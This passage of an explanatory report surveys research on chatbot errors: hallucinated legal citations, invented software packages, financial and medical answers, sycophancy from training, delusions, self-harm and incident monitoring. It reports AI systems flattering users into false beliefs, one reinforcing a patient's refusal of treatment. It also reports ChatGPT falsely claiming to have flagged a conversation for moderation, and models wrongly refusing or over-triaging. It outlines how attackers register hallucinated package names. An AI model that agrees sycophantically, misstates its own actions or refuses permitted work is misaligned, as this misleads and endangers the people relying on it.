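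The database is also a poor basis for comparing chatbots. Vaquill examined the 587 US entries that involve lawyers and found a named tool in only 117. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mentioned Claude, but more lawyers may use ChatGPT. Not every entry records a punishment. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, and others record a warning or an order to explain.

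People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries, more than lawyers do. This doesn't mean that they are more careless, since self-representation is common. Lou and Shin (2026) report in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that about three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. They argue that these users are also more likely to get a false answer, because they may leave out important facts or build a mistaken legal idea into the question.

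### Invented software packages

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of reusable code, by typing a name that their software looks up in a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a chatbot writes a program, it often names packages to install, and some of those packages do not exist.

An attacker can use this mistake to break into computers. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions, collects the package names they invent, and registers malicious code under one of those names. Later, a programmer asks a similar question, receives the same invented name, and installs the attacker's code. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Churilov (2026) estimates in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that collecting the names on the scale of his study would cost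 about $1,160.

Churilov put nearly 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models in April 2026. In November he checked the package names they had suggested against the live registries, counting a package as invented only if it did not exist when the model named it. Invented packages made up between 3.63 per cent of package mentions, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 5.02 per cent, for GPT-5.4-mini. An earlier version of his paper had reported 4.62 to 6.10 per cent. Those figures were higher mainly because he had counted some real packages as invented when their names in code differed from their names in the registry.

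GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per response, at 2.15 per cent. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5 per cent of the prompts, and those responses could not contain an invented package. Without them, its rate per response would be about 3.1 per cent, the third highest of the five models.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one could reach customers of several companies. Attackers do not seem to have exploited this much yet. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and some of those people may have been researchers or defenders. At least one registration contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

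These rates come from direct tests of the models. Half the questions came from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and another model wrote the other half. The models invented fewer packages on the forum questions. Churilov reused both sets of questions from an earlier study. The questions had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower the rates. He did not test coding agents, which can look up a package before installing it.

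### A Korean financial chatbot

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few figures from a company's own deployed service. An industry partner ran an internal field test of a financial chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. Human assessors read 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as errors, a broad category that included outdated documents and answers that needed trimming. Finance experts examined 434 of the flagged answers in detail and confirmed 224 of them (51.6 per cent) as hallucinations.

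Cho and colleagues then applied that share to all the flagged answers:

960 × 224/434 ≈ 495 hallucinations

495/2,265 ≈ 21.9 per cent of all answers

This assumes that the 434 examined answers resembled the 526 unexamined ones, and Cho and colleagues do not explain how the partner chose the 434. If the experts had begun with the most suspicious cases, the true figure would be lower. It could range from 9.9 per cent, if none of the other 526 answers were hallucinations, to 33.1 per cent, if all of them were.

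The estimate also assumes that the assessors missed no hallucinations in the 1,305 answers they did not flag. If 5 per cent of those answers contained one, the overall rate would rise to about 25 per cent. Assessors can easily overlook one wrong number in a fluent answer, so they seem likely to have missed some.

Cho and colleagues count irrelevant answers, and refusals to answer when the documents contained the answer, as hallucinations, although neither need involve a false or unsupported statement. Without those 32 cases, the estimate falls to about 19 per cent. The flagged errors also included poor handling of attempts to trick the chatbot, which suggests that not all the questions were typical of customers. The figure is best read as a rough estimate for one service during one test.

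### Which errors users can notice

| Setting | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|
| Software | The installation fails, unless someone has registered the invented name |
| Court filings | A search for the case in a legal database |
| Search summaries and news | Reading the cited page, or a second source if the page is wrong |
| Finance | Comparing the answer with the current rules or the product's terms |

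When a chatbot invents a software package, the error is normally the easiest kind to notice, because the programmer's computer looks for the package and reports that it does not exist. Once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds without a warning, and the error becomes one of the hardest to notice.

A false citation is also easy to catch for anyone who knows where to look, and the other side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to look. The person who used the chatbot may be less able to catch it. Lou and Shin expect people without lawyers to be worse at spotting errors, especially when an answer agrees with what they already believed about the law.

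Whether users notice an error in a news or search summary depends mostly on whether they read anything else. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi saw the contradiction because a headline about Hogan's death appeared directly below. But only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38 per cent.

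Bank customers may be the least likely to notice a false answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about the conditions of a loan usually doesn't know them, and a plausible invented condition looks just like a real one. The customer might learn the truth only when the bank refuses the loan, and might never connect the refusal with the chatbot. Invented details were the most common kind of hallucination in the Korean test, making up 73 of the 224 confirmed cases.

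Because of these differences, a company that relies on complaints to find its chatbot's errors would hear about many failed installations and few invented loan conditions, even if both were equally common.

### Why one chatbot error rate would mean little

The percentages from these settings measure different things, because Xu and colleagues counted claims and the EBU counted whole answers. Roughly 7,600 of Xu and colleagues' searches produced Overviews. If the 98,020 claims came from all of these, the average Overview contained about 13 claims, of which 1.4 lacked support. The share of Overviews with at least one unsupported claim could therefore be much higher than 11 per cent.

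Changing what counts as an error can reverse a ranking. In a separate controlled test, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each respond to 404 financial questions. When they counted only responses that contradicted the documents, added unsupported claims or missed the point, GPT-4o had the lower error rate, at 3.5 per cent compared with Gemini's 5.2 per cent. When they also counted questions that the models wrongly refused, and answers that the models gave when the documents contained none, GPT-4o's rate rose to 53 per cent and Gemini's to 17 per cent.

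An overall rate would also depend on what people asked, just as a benchmark score depends on the choice of questions. If a chatbot makes more errors about finance than in casual conversation, a rise in casual use would lower its overall rate without making customers with financial questions safer. The rate would also count an answer with a wrong museum date the same as one recommending a package that installs malware.

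Separate rates for separate uses would be more informative, if each came with its definition and denominator. The EBU has called for something similar in news, asking AI developers to regularly publish their results on news by language and market.

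## Dangerous answers about health, self-harm, delusions and violence

Some answers are dangerous because they agree with the user. In 2025 an AI system convinced Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors whose study the system had cited, and they contradicted the system. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026) gives the case as an example of sycophancy, because the system reinforced Riley's belief despite the evidence against it. Dangerous answers can also have other causes, such as a user leaving out a crucial symptom or a delusion growing over months of conversation.

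### Training that rewards agreement

To train a chatbot on people's ratings, a developer has raters compare two answers and choose the better one. A program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model scores those answers higher, and the chatbot learns to agree more often.

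Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name of the training method.) In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer changes according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose raters prefer an answer endorsing the user's false belief 60 per cent of the time, or by odds of 1.5 to 1. In the most widely used scoring model, each unit of β then multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by 1.5. If the chatbot originally endorsed the belief 30 per cent of the time, it would endorse it 39 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 76 per cent at β = 5. A chatbot that originally agreed only 1 per cent of the time would reach just 7 per cent at β = 5, so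 the training does the most damage when the chatbot's original answers were mixed.

Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often scored agreeing with users above correcting them, and that this gap predicted which way the chatbot's behaviour would shift. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

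A company may have a commercial reason not to do this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to return, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. A company that judged its chatbot by ratings and repeat visits would prefer the sycophantic version.

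Manoranjan and colleagues measured how easily nine models change their diagnoses under pressure from a patient. They rewrote 1,391 medical cases as patients' descriptions of their symptoms and asked each model for a ranked list of diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a particular diagnosis without adding new symptoms. When the patient's diagnosis was wrong, the models made it their top diagnosis in 23.2 per cent of conversations on average. The rate was 43.0 per cent for patients who said they had a rare disease and doctors had always dismissed them.

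Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT at the time of the test, did best. Sonnet adopted a wrong diagnosis that closely resembled the right one in 10.7 per cent of conversations, and Luna did in 15.7 per cent. When the patient claimed to have a disease that Manoranjan and colleagues had made up, Sonnet never accepted it and Luna accepted it 2.8 per cent of the time. Google's older Gemma-3-27B accepted it half the time.

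Luna was less steady than these figures suggest. It changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of the conversations about closely related diseases, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. Across the nine models, a patient who expressed mild doubt without naming any disease caused more changes than most of the patients who named one. The patient gave no medical reason for any of these changes, though some may have been improvements, because half or more of a model's first diagnoses can be wrong on the harder cases.

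### Facts that users leave out

A chatbot can also give unsafe advice because the user has left out an important fact. Andrew Bean and colleagues studied this problem in a randomised trial, which the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) summarises. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. When given the full text of a scenario, three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified the condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3 per cent, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

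The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in these scenarios and decide what to do. Some used one of the chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Chatbot users identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right next step in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than the comparison group did. Two participants described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot sent them to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room.

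Accuracy in naming the disease fell from 95 to 34 per cent, but choosing the right next step matters more for safety. On that measure, accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower when a person was involved. The models alone had already got 44 per cent of cases wrong when given all the facts.

Those models are now outdated, and later studies have looked at whether chatbots can draw out the missing facts. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots. One left users to decide what to mention, and the other four interviewed them about their symptoms before offering diagnoses. The interviewing chatbots were 27.57 per cent more accurate on average, counting an answer as accurate if the right diagnosis was among its top five. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbots,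 although they could not ask questions.

These results depend on the participants who reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other clinician. There were only 1,228 of them, and a panel of doctors examined 517 of their cases. The accuracy figures would leave out anyone who felt reassured by the chatbot and never saw a doctor, and a dangerous answer would be most likely to harm those people. The basic chatbot also used an old model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

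Newer models still often give advice before asking questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on messages from patients, some of which lacked the information needed to choose a level of care. The researchers told the models to be brief, safe and focused on action. When the right response was to ask for more information, only 33.5 per cent of replies did so as their main step.

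Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" In May 2026 ChatGPT replied with advice to sit down and sip water, then a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, then some questions. They argue that a dizzy person may struggle to find the step that matters. But if the user never answers the questions, that list may be their only protection. The scoring also depended on GPT-5.5, which assigned each reply to a single category even when it combined several kinds of advice.

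Chatbots have done better on narrower tasks. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that offered 5,960 US adults help preparing for a medical appointment. Users of two specialised chatbots were more likely to feel prepared than users of a basic one, and clinicians rated all three similarly high for safety. In another study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 clinic patients while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to up to six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). That study had no comparison group, and 98 patients are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

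Leaving something out can also make the chatbot's own answer dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. In a related trial, AI assistance improved the plans of 101 doctors, but the doctors often left out the AI's valuable suggestions. Medical training therefore doesn't fully solve the problem that Bean and colleagues observed in the public.

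### A disputed figure for missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. The best-known test of it concerns triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 60 short patient cases and varied details such as race, sex and access to care, producing 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 52 per cent of responses to clear emergencies. It recommended too much care in 65 per cent of responses to patients who could safely have stayed at home.

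The 52 per cent figure is 33 out of 64 responses, and all 64 came from four cases describing two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. It seems to have recognised obvious emergencies but missed some that were still developing.

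OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health works through conversation, with follow-up questions, whereas the researchers had required a single recommendation from a single message. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the product had reached millions of users, but OpenAI said that only a limited number had access.

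Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated the test with six other leading models. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia. The models' results on the four emergency cases depended heavily on how they had to answer:

| Message and form of answer | Emergencies rated less urgent than they were |
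|---|---|
| Original wording, answer with a letter from A to D | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer with a letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer in that 50 per cent recommended care on the same day. The original scale had no same-day option, so the graders placed these answers in the 24-to-48-hour category. The scale therefore exaggerated the delay, although waiting until later in the day could still be dangerous for someone who is struggling to breathe.

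These results weaken the 52 per cent as a general figure for chatbots, but they do not vindicate OpenAI. More natural wording with free-text answers slightly lowered accuracy across all 60 cases, from 81.8 to 78.7 per cent. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also used single messages, so they did not test whether a conversation would have helped. A conversation would help only if the chatbot asked for the missing fact, and the models Hua and colleagues tested often did not. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Lin's blog post for the American Academy of Family Physicians, also concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking the right questions.

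### Self-harm and violence

Chatbots have missed fewer emergencies in tests of psychiatric cases. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave 15 chatbots 112 cases involving, for example, suicidal thoughts, psychosis or risk to other people. The chatbots chose among four levels of urgency. They underrated the urgency in 23 of 415 answers to emergency cases, or 5.5 per cent, and in all 23 they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Among cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians considered emergencies, the rate was 8.1 per cent.

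The remaining 763 of the 786 wrong ratings were too urgent. Excessive caution is less dangerous than a missed emergency, but it can send people to crowded emergency departments needlessly, and users who see constant warnings may start to ignore them.

In the cases they missed, the chatbots often identified a severe deterioration but rated the person as able to wait because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. They also reported high confidence in all 23 wrong ratings, so a warning based on stated confidence would not have caught these errors.

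The test conditions favoured the chatbots. Each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words, and the instructions identified the task as psychiatric triage. A person in crisis may write one ambiguous line in the middle of a conversation about something else, so the 5.5 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in ordinary use.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in displaying a banner linking to a US crisis line. They wrote 14 versions of cases involving suicidal thoughts and tested each 16 times. The banner appeared for only four of the 14. It was less reliable when the patient had identified a method of self-harm, which normally signals greater danger. In one case, it appeared in all 16 responses, but in none after the researchers added normal blood test results, which don't measure suicide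 risk.

ChatGPT Health recommended prompt professional help in that case with or without the test results, so a missing banner doesn't mean that the chatbot ignored the danger. But someone in distress may notice a crisis number more easily than a sentence in a long answer, and a company that promises such a safeguard needs to know when it fails.

It is harder to test how chatbots respond to someone who may become violent, because the danger can develop inside a fictional role-play. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which bases simulated conversations on real cases, includes the case of a 21-year-old British man who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot "girlfriend" called Sarai on the companion app Replika. He later attempted to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot safety, the court heard that Sarai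 had influenced him, and the judge found that he was psychotic but still criminally responsible. Testing a chatbot with one message that plainly describes a threat is a poor way to reproduce a long romantic role-play that includes the threat.

### Long conversations and delusions

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Long conversations may encourage delusions because a language model continues all the text it receives, including its own earlier replies. If those replies treated a user's imagined secret mission as real, the most natural continuation is to keep doing so. The company's safety instructions also make up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows, and a filter that checks one message at a time can miss a danger that builds gradually.

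A chatbot's memory can carry the problem into the next conversation. A user who opens a new chat for a second opinion may get an answer from a model that already has the secret mission in its memory. A persona, meaning a consistent name and personality, can deepen the user's reliance by making the chatbot seem like a friend or partner. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* describes a Florida man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who became attached to a ChatGPT persona called Juliette and believed OpenAI had killed her.

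The evidence for these mechanisms is growing but uneven. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research in which models began to validate users only after several exchanges, and another study in which models trained to be warmer endorsed more false beliefs. But in their own test, most changes in diagnosis came after the patient's first objection, so the problem doesn't always take a long conversation to appear. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, suggest that safeguards may weaken in long conversations, citing *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to delusions, and a study of how conversation history affects their answers.

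Morrin and colleagues also analysed 185 reports of mental harm that people had linked to chatbots, the largest set of real cases described here. Users submitted 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others submitted the other 90. The Human Line Project, a support group, gathered them through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians read each report and recorded the symptoms and events it described.

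| Feature of the report | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 46 (48%) | 56 (62%) |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 36 (38%) | 23 (26%) |
| Isolation | 29 (31%) | 76 (84%) |
| Relationship breakdown | 18 (19%) | 43 (48%) |
| Job loss | 13 (14%) | 18 (20%) |
| Hospital admission | 19 (20%) | 20 (22%) |

Of the 102 reports that described delusions, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious, and 35 involved beliefs about being persecuted. Morrin and colleagues suggest that grandiose beliefs may have been more common than persecutory ones because of sycophancy, since a flattering chatbot is more likely to confirm that someone is a genius than that they are in danger. Of all 185 reports, 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts, five described harm to others, and four, all second-hand, described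 a death by suicide.

Relatives were much more likely than users to report isolation. They may have seen what the user could not, or written only about the worst cases. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from others, which makes a positive answer more likely. In 71 per cent of reports, two clinicians agreed on whether delusions were present. A third clinician settled the differences.

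These percentages don't measure how common such harm is among chatbot users. The reports came from people who had found a support group and wanted to describe harm, so unharmed users had no reason to respond, and many harmed users may never have seen the form. Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a week, but dividing the 126 reports that mention ChatGPT by that number would not give a meaningful rate, because nobody knows what share of cases the survey captured. The high share of reports that involve ChatGPT may simply reflect how many people use it.

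The reports also can't establish what caused the harm. Most people who gave a date said it began between April and September 2025. That timing fits two changes made in April, an unusually sycophantic GPT-4o update and the introduction of memory across chats. But it could also reflect growing use of chatbots, or the survey's opening in August, which would tend to attract people with recent problems. The survey had no comparison group of similar people who had not used a chatbot. Two of the researchers receive OpenAI funding for other work, and another runs the Human Line Project, but neither connection affects these limits.

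### Whether chatbots cause the harm

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which examines whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" instead because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it. A chatbot might start a crisis in someone who was well and worsen an existing one in someone else. People already in crisis might also be drawn to chatbots, and the conversation might help some of them.

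The best evidence that chatbots contribute to harm is the advice they have given. *Lost in Delusion* describes a man who came to believe he was living in a simulation. A chatbot told him to stop taking his prescribed medication and cut off everyone he knew. He had recently been through a breakup, and no one can know how he would have fared without the chatbot. But the advice made harm more likely, so it was dangerous even if he would have become ill anyway.

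Other cases have strong alternative explanations. One woman developed psychosis while trying to "resurrect" a dead sibling through a chatbot, but she had gone 36 hours without enough sleep and had started taking stimulants again. A man with similar symptoms had a history of drug-induced psychosis, was taking hormones and was barely sleeping. The chatbot may have shaped what these people believed without causing their psychosis.

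Heavy use can also be an early symptom. A person entering a manic episode sleeps less and talks more, and a chatbot is available all night. In Morrin and colleagues' study, 52 of the 95 first-hand reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The published total of 32 per cent understates how common this was, because the form for relatives did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, so some of the reported isolation may have preceded the chatbot use.

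ChatGPT has so many users that alarming transcripts would exist even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's risk of psychosis. If one person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users, and some of them would discuss their delusions with it.

Chatbots may also help some people. The chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' test usually recommended prompt care, which could get a person to a doctor sooner than no answer would. But users' feeling that a chatbot helped them is weak evidence that it did, because people also rate sycophantic answers more highly. A trial of whether chatbots help would have to measure outcomes such as hospital admissions and suicide attempts as well as satisfaction.

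Dated medical records and complete conversations would show whether a person's symptoms began before heavy use and whether the chatbot introduced a belief or repeated one. If the symptoms came first, the chatbot did not originally cause them, but it might still have made them worse. To measure that, researchers would need to follow similar people with different levels of use, starting before anyone became ill. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that track people over time and relate harm to changes in the models.

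A randomised trial would be more convincing still. Researchers could not ethically give people a chatbot they expected to feed delusions, but they could randomly give some users a version with memory switched off or one that challenged false beliefs more strongly. If those users had fewer crises than users of the ordinary version, the ordinary version was probably contributing to them. The trial would have to be very large. If one in 10,000 users of the modified version had a crisis each year and the ordinary version doubled that risk, a year-long trial with 10,000 people in each group would produce only about one case in the first group and two in the second. With a million in each group, it would produce about 100 and 200, enough to detect the difference.

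Companies with hundreds of millions of users could run trials of that size. When an update reaches some users before others, they could also compare the two groups. They know which version each person used and what it told them, but usually not who later went to hospital. To find out, they would need to work with health services under strict privacy rules.

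## How errors are recorded and how many are missed

Most chatbot errors happen in private conversations, so the public learns of one only if somebody notices it and reports it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, connect it with an AI system, record it and report it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and accepted as an incident. If half of the errors were lost at each of these six steps, only one in 64 would be listed. Few users skip some of the steps by going to a journalist, as Vidhay Reddy did with the Gemini message.

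### What users notice and report

Many users never notice a false answer, and people harmed by one may not connect the harm with the chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers may be unable to detect harms whose effects are spread thinly, so these become known only if the people affected report them.

Users who want to complain may not manage to. ChatGPT told one user that his conversation had triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag" and that it would also flag the conversation manually. According to Futurism, Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, pointed out that ChatGPT can do neither. Someone who received that answer could reasonably think OpenAI had received the complaint.

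### What automated monitors catch

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to immature monitoring, since almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

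That 38.3 per cent includes incidents found by Microsoft's engineers as well as by its customers, and most of the incidents were probably not false answers. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 49.8 per cent involved slow or failing services, 35.7 per cent involved failed deployments and 14.5 per cent involved bad output, including faults in content filters. Bad output is harder for a monitor to catch because the software runs normally and returns an answer without an error code. Users often reported these incidents, so the share found by people may well be higher than 38.3 per cent for false answers.

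Dangerous conversations are hard to detect partly because they are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier caught 99 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest. In a million messages, it would catch 495 of the 500 but also flag 9,995 harmless ones, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would be false. With a stricter threshold, the classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger.

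A classifier also detects only the kinds of content the company has set it to detect. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a Khaleej Times news investigation, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

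OpenAI has since added such checks, but outside testers dispute how well they work. ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, is meant to alert a linked parent when a child may be in serious danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested it on more than a dozen new accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating and received no alerts. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes writing about cutting herself. Other conversations lasted up to an hour.

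Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the testers received two alerts across 450 prompts. OpenAI replied that linking the accounts and activating the alerts can take several hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters' reporting, gives both sides. A conversation with many prompts may need only one alert, so the result can't be read as a detection rate of 0.4 per cent. The tests also can't show whether the classifiers missed the conversations or the system recognised them and failed to notify anyone. But OpenAI's explanation implies that a family could go without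 working alerts for hours after linking its accounts.

### What staff pass on

Staff may not be able to read everything the classifiers flag. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

A warning can also reach senior people without changing the product. In March 2025 OpenAI's executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT. That month a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported troubling findings about heavy users. Safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months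 later, after reports of severe effects on some users, according to the version of the news investigation on the MIT Media Lab website. The doubts about the study may have been reasonable, but the users' emails were separate evidence of a problem.

A company can detect a serious case and respond under its own rules without telling anyone outside. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged violent chats linked to an 18-year-old in Canada, and the company banned the account. Staff debated alerting the authorities but did not, and the user was later accused of eight killings, according to BingX's *OpenAI weighed police alert in June 2025 after flagged chats*, a brief repost of news coverage. The chats are evidence of a dangerous user, but not necessarily of a chatbot error. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists revoking access among the measures it takes against people who may be planning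 violence.

### How cases reach the public databases

Companies report fewer than 2 per cent of incidents in their own filings, so the public databases depend mainly on journalists. Each database collects journalists' stories differently.

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to send in news articles and some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Editors then decide what counts as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the database in 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, 84 per cent of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit what they happen to read, and a ranking of top contributors encourages them to send more.

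The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also accepts submissions from the public. It includes events that only might have caused harm, but its definition requires an event that "becomes public", as Sidhu and colleagues report. An error that a company keeps secret is therefore not an incident under this definition.

The OECD's monitor gets articles from a news platform, already grouped by event. In 2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It processes the news in four-day windows, so it may count a case again when newspapers return to it weeks later, for example because the family has sued. It also picks up articles about general trends rather than particular events.

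All three are more likely to record a shocking chatbot message that spreads online in English than a harm that is slow, private or hard to trace. They are unlikely to record a false loan condition that costs a customer in a small country some money. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the totals are still a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, despite the double counting, because so many cases never reach a database.

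A rising total is harder to interpret, because it combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Suppose people have three times as many conversations with chatbots, each conversation becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report each case. Recorded incidents would triple (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though each conversation had become safer.

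### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology, which faces similar problems with diseases for which doctors record only some cases. They begin with a precise question in four parts, abbreviated as SORT. The subject is who or what is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, the risk event is the harm to count, and the timeframe is the period over which to count it. The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

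The analyst next estimates exposure and total harm separately, for two periods in a row. The quality of the evidence determines how much confidence each estimate deserves:

- Tier 1 is a direct figure from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources, with the incident databases supplying a minimum for harm.
- Tier 3 is a range from experts, for cases where no public figures support even a rough estimate.
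- Tier 4 is no estimate, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The result is only as certain as the weaker of the two estimates. Dividing harm by exposure in each period shows whether each occasion has become more or less dangerous, and the two trends together give one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
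|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Targeted protection |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue the current approach |

If the evidence cannot establish both trends, the question is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a useful finding because it shows what data to collect.

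The trajectories describe change, not scale. Harm labeled "mitigating" can still be large and growing if use grows faster than the danger of each use falls. The comparison also uses only two totals, so it would miss a sharp rise in harm that reversed within a single year.

### The case study on chatbots and self-harm

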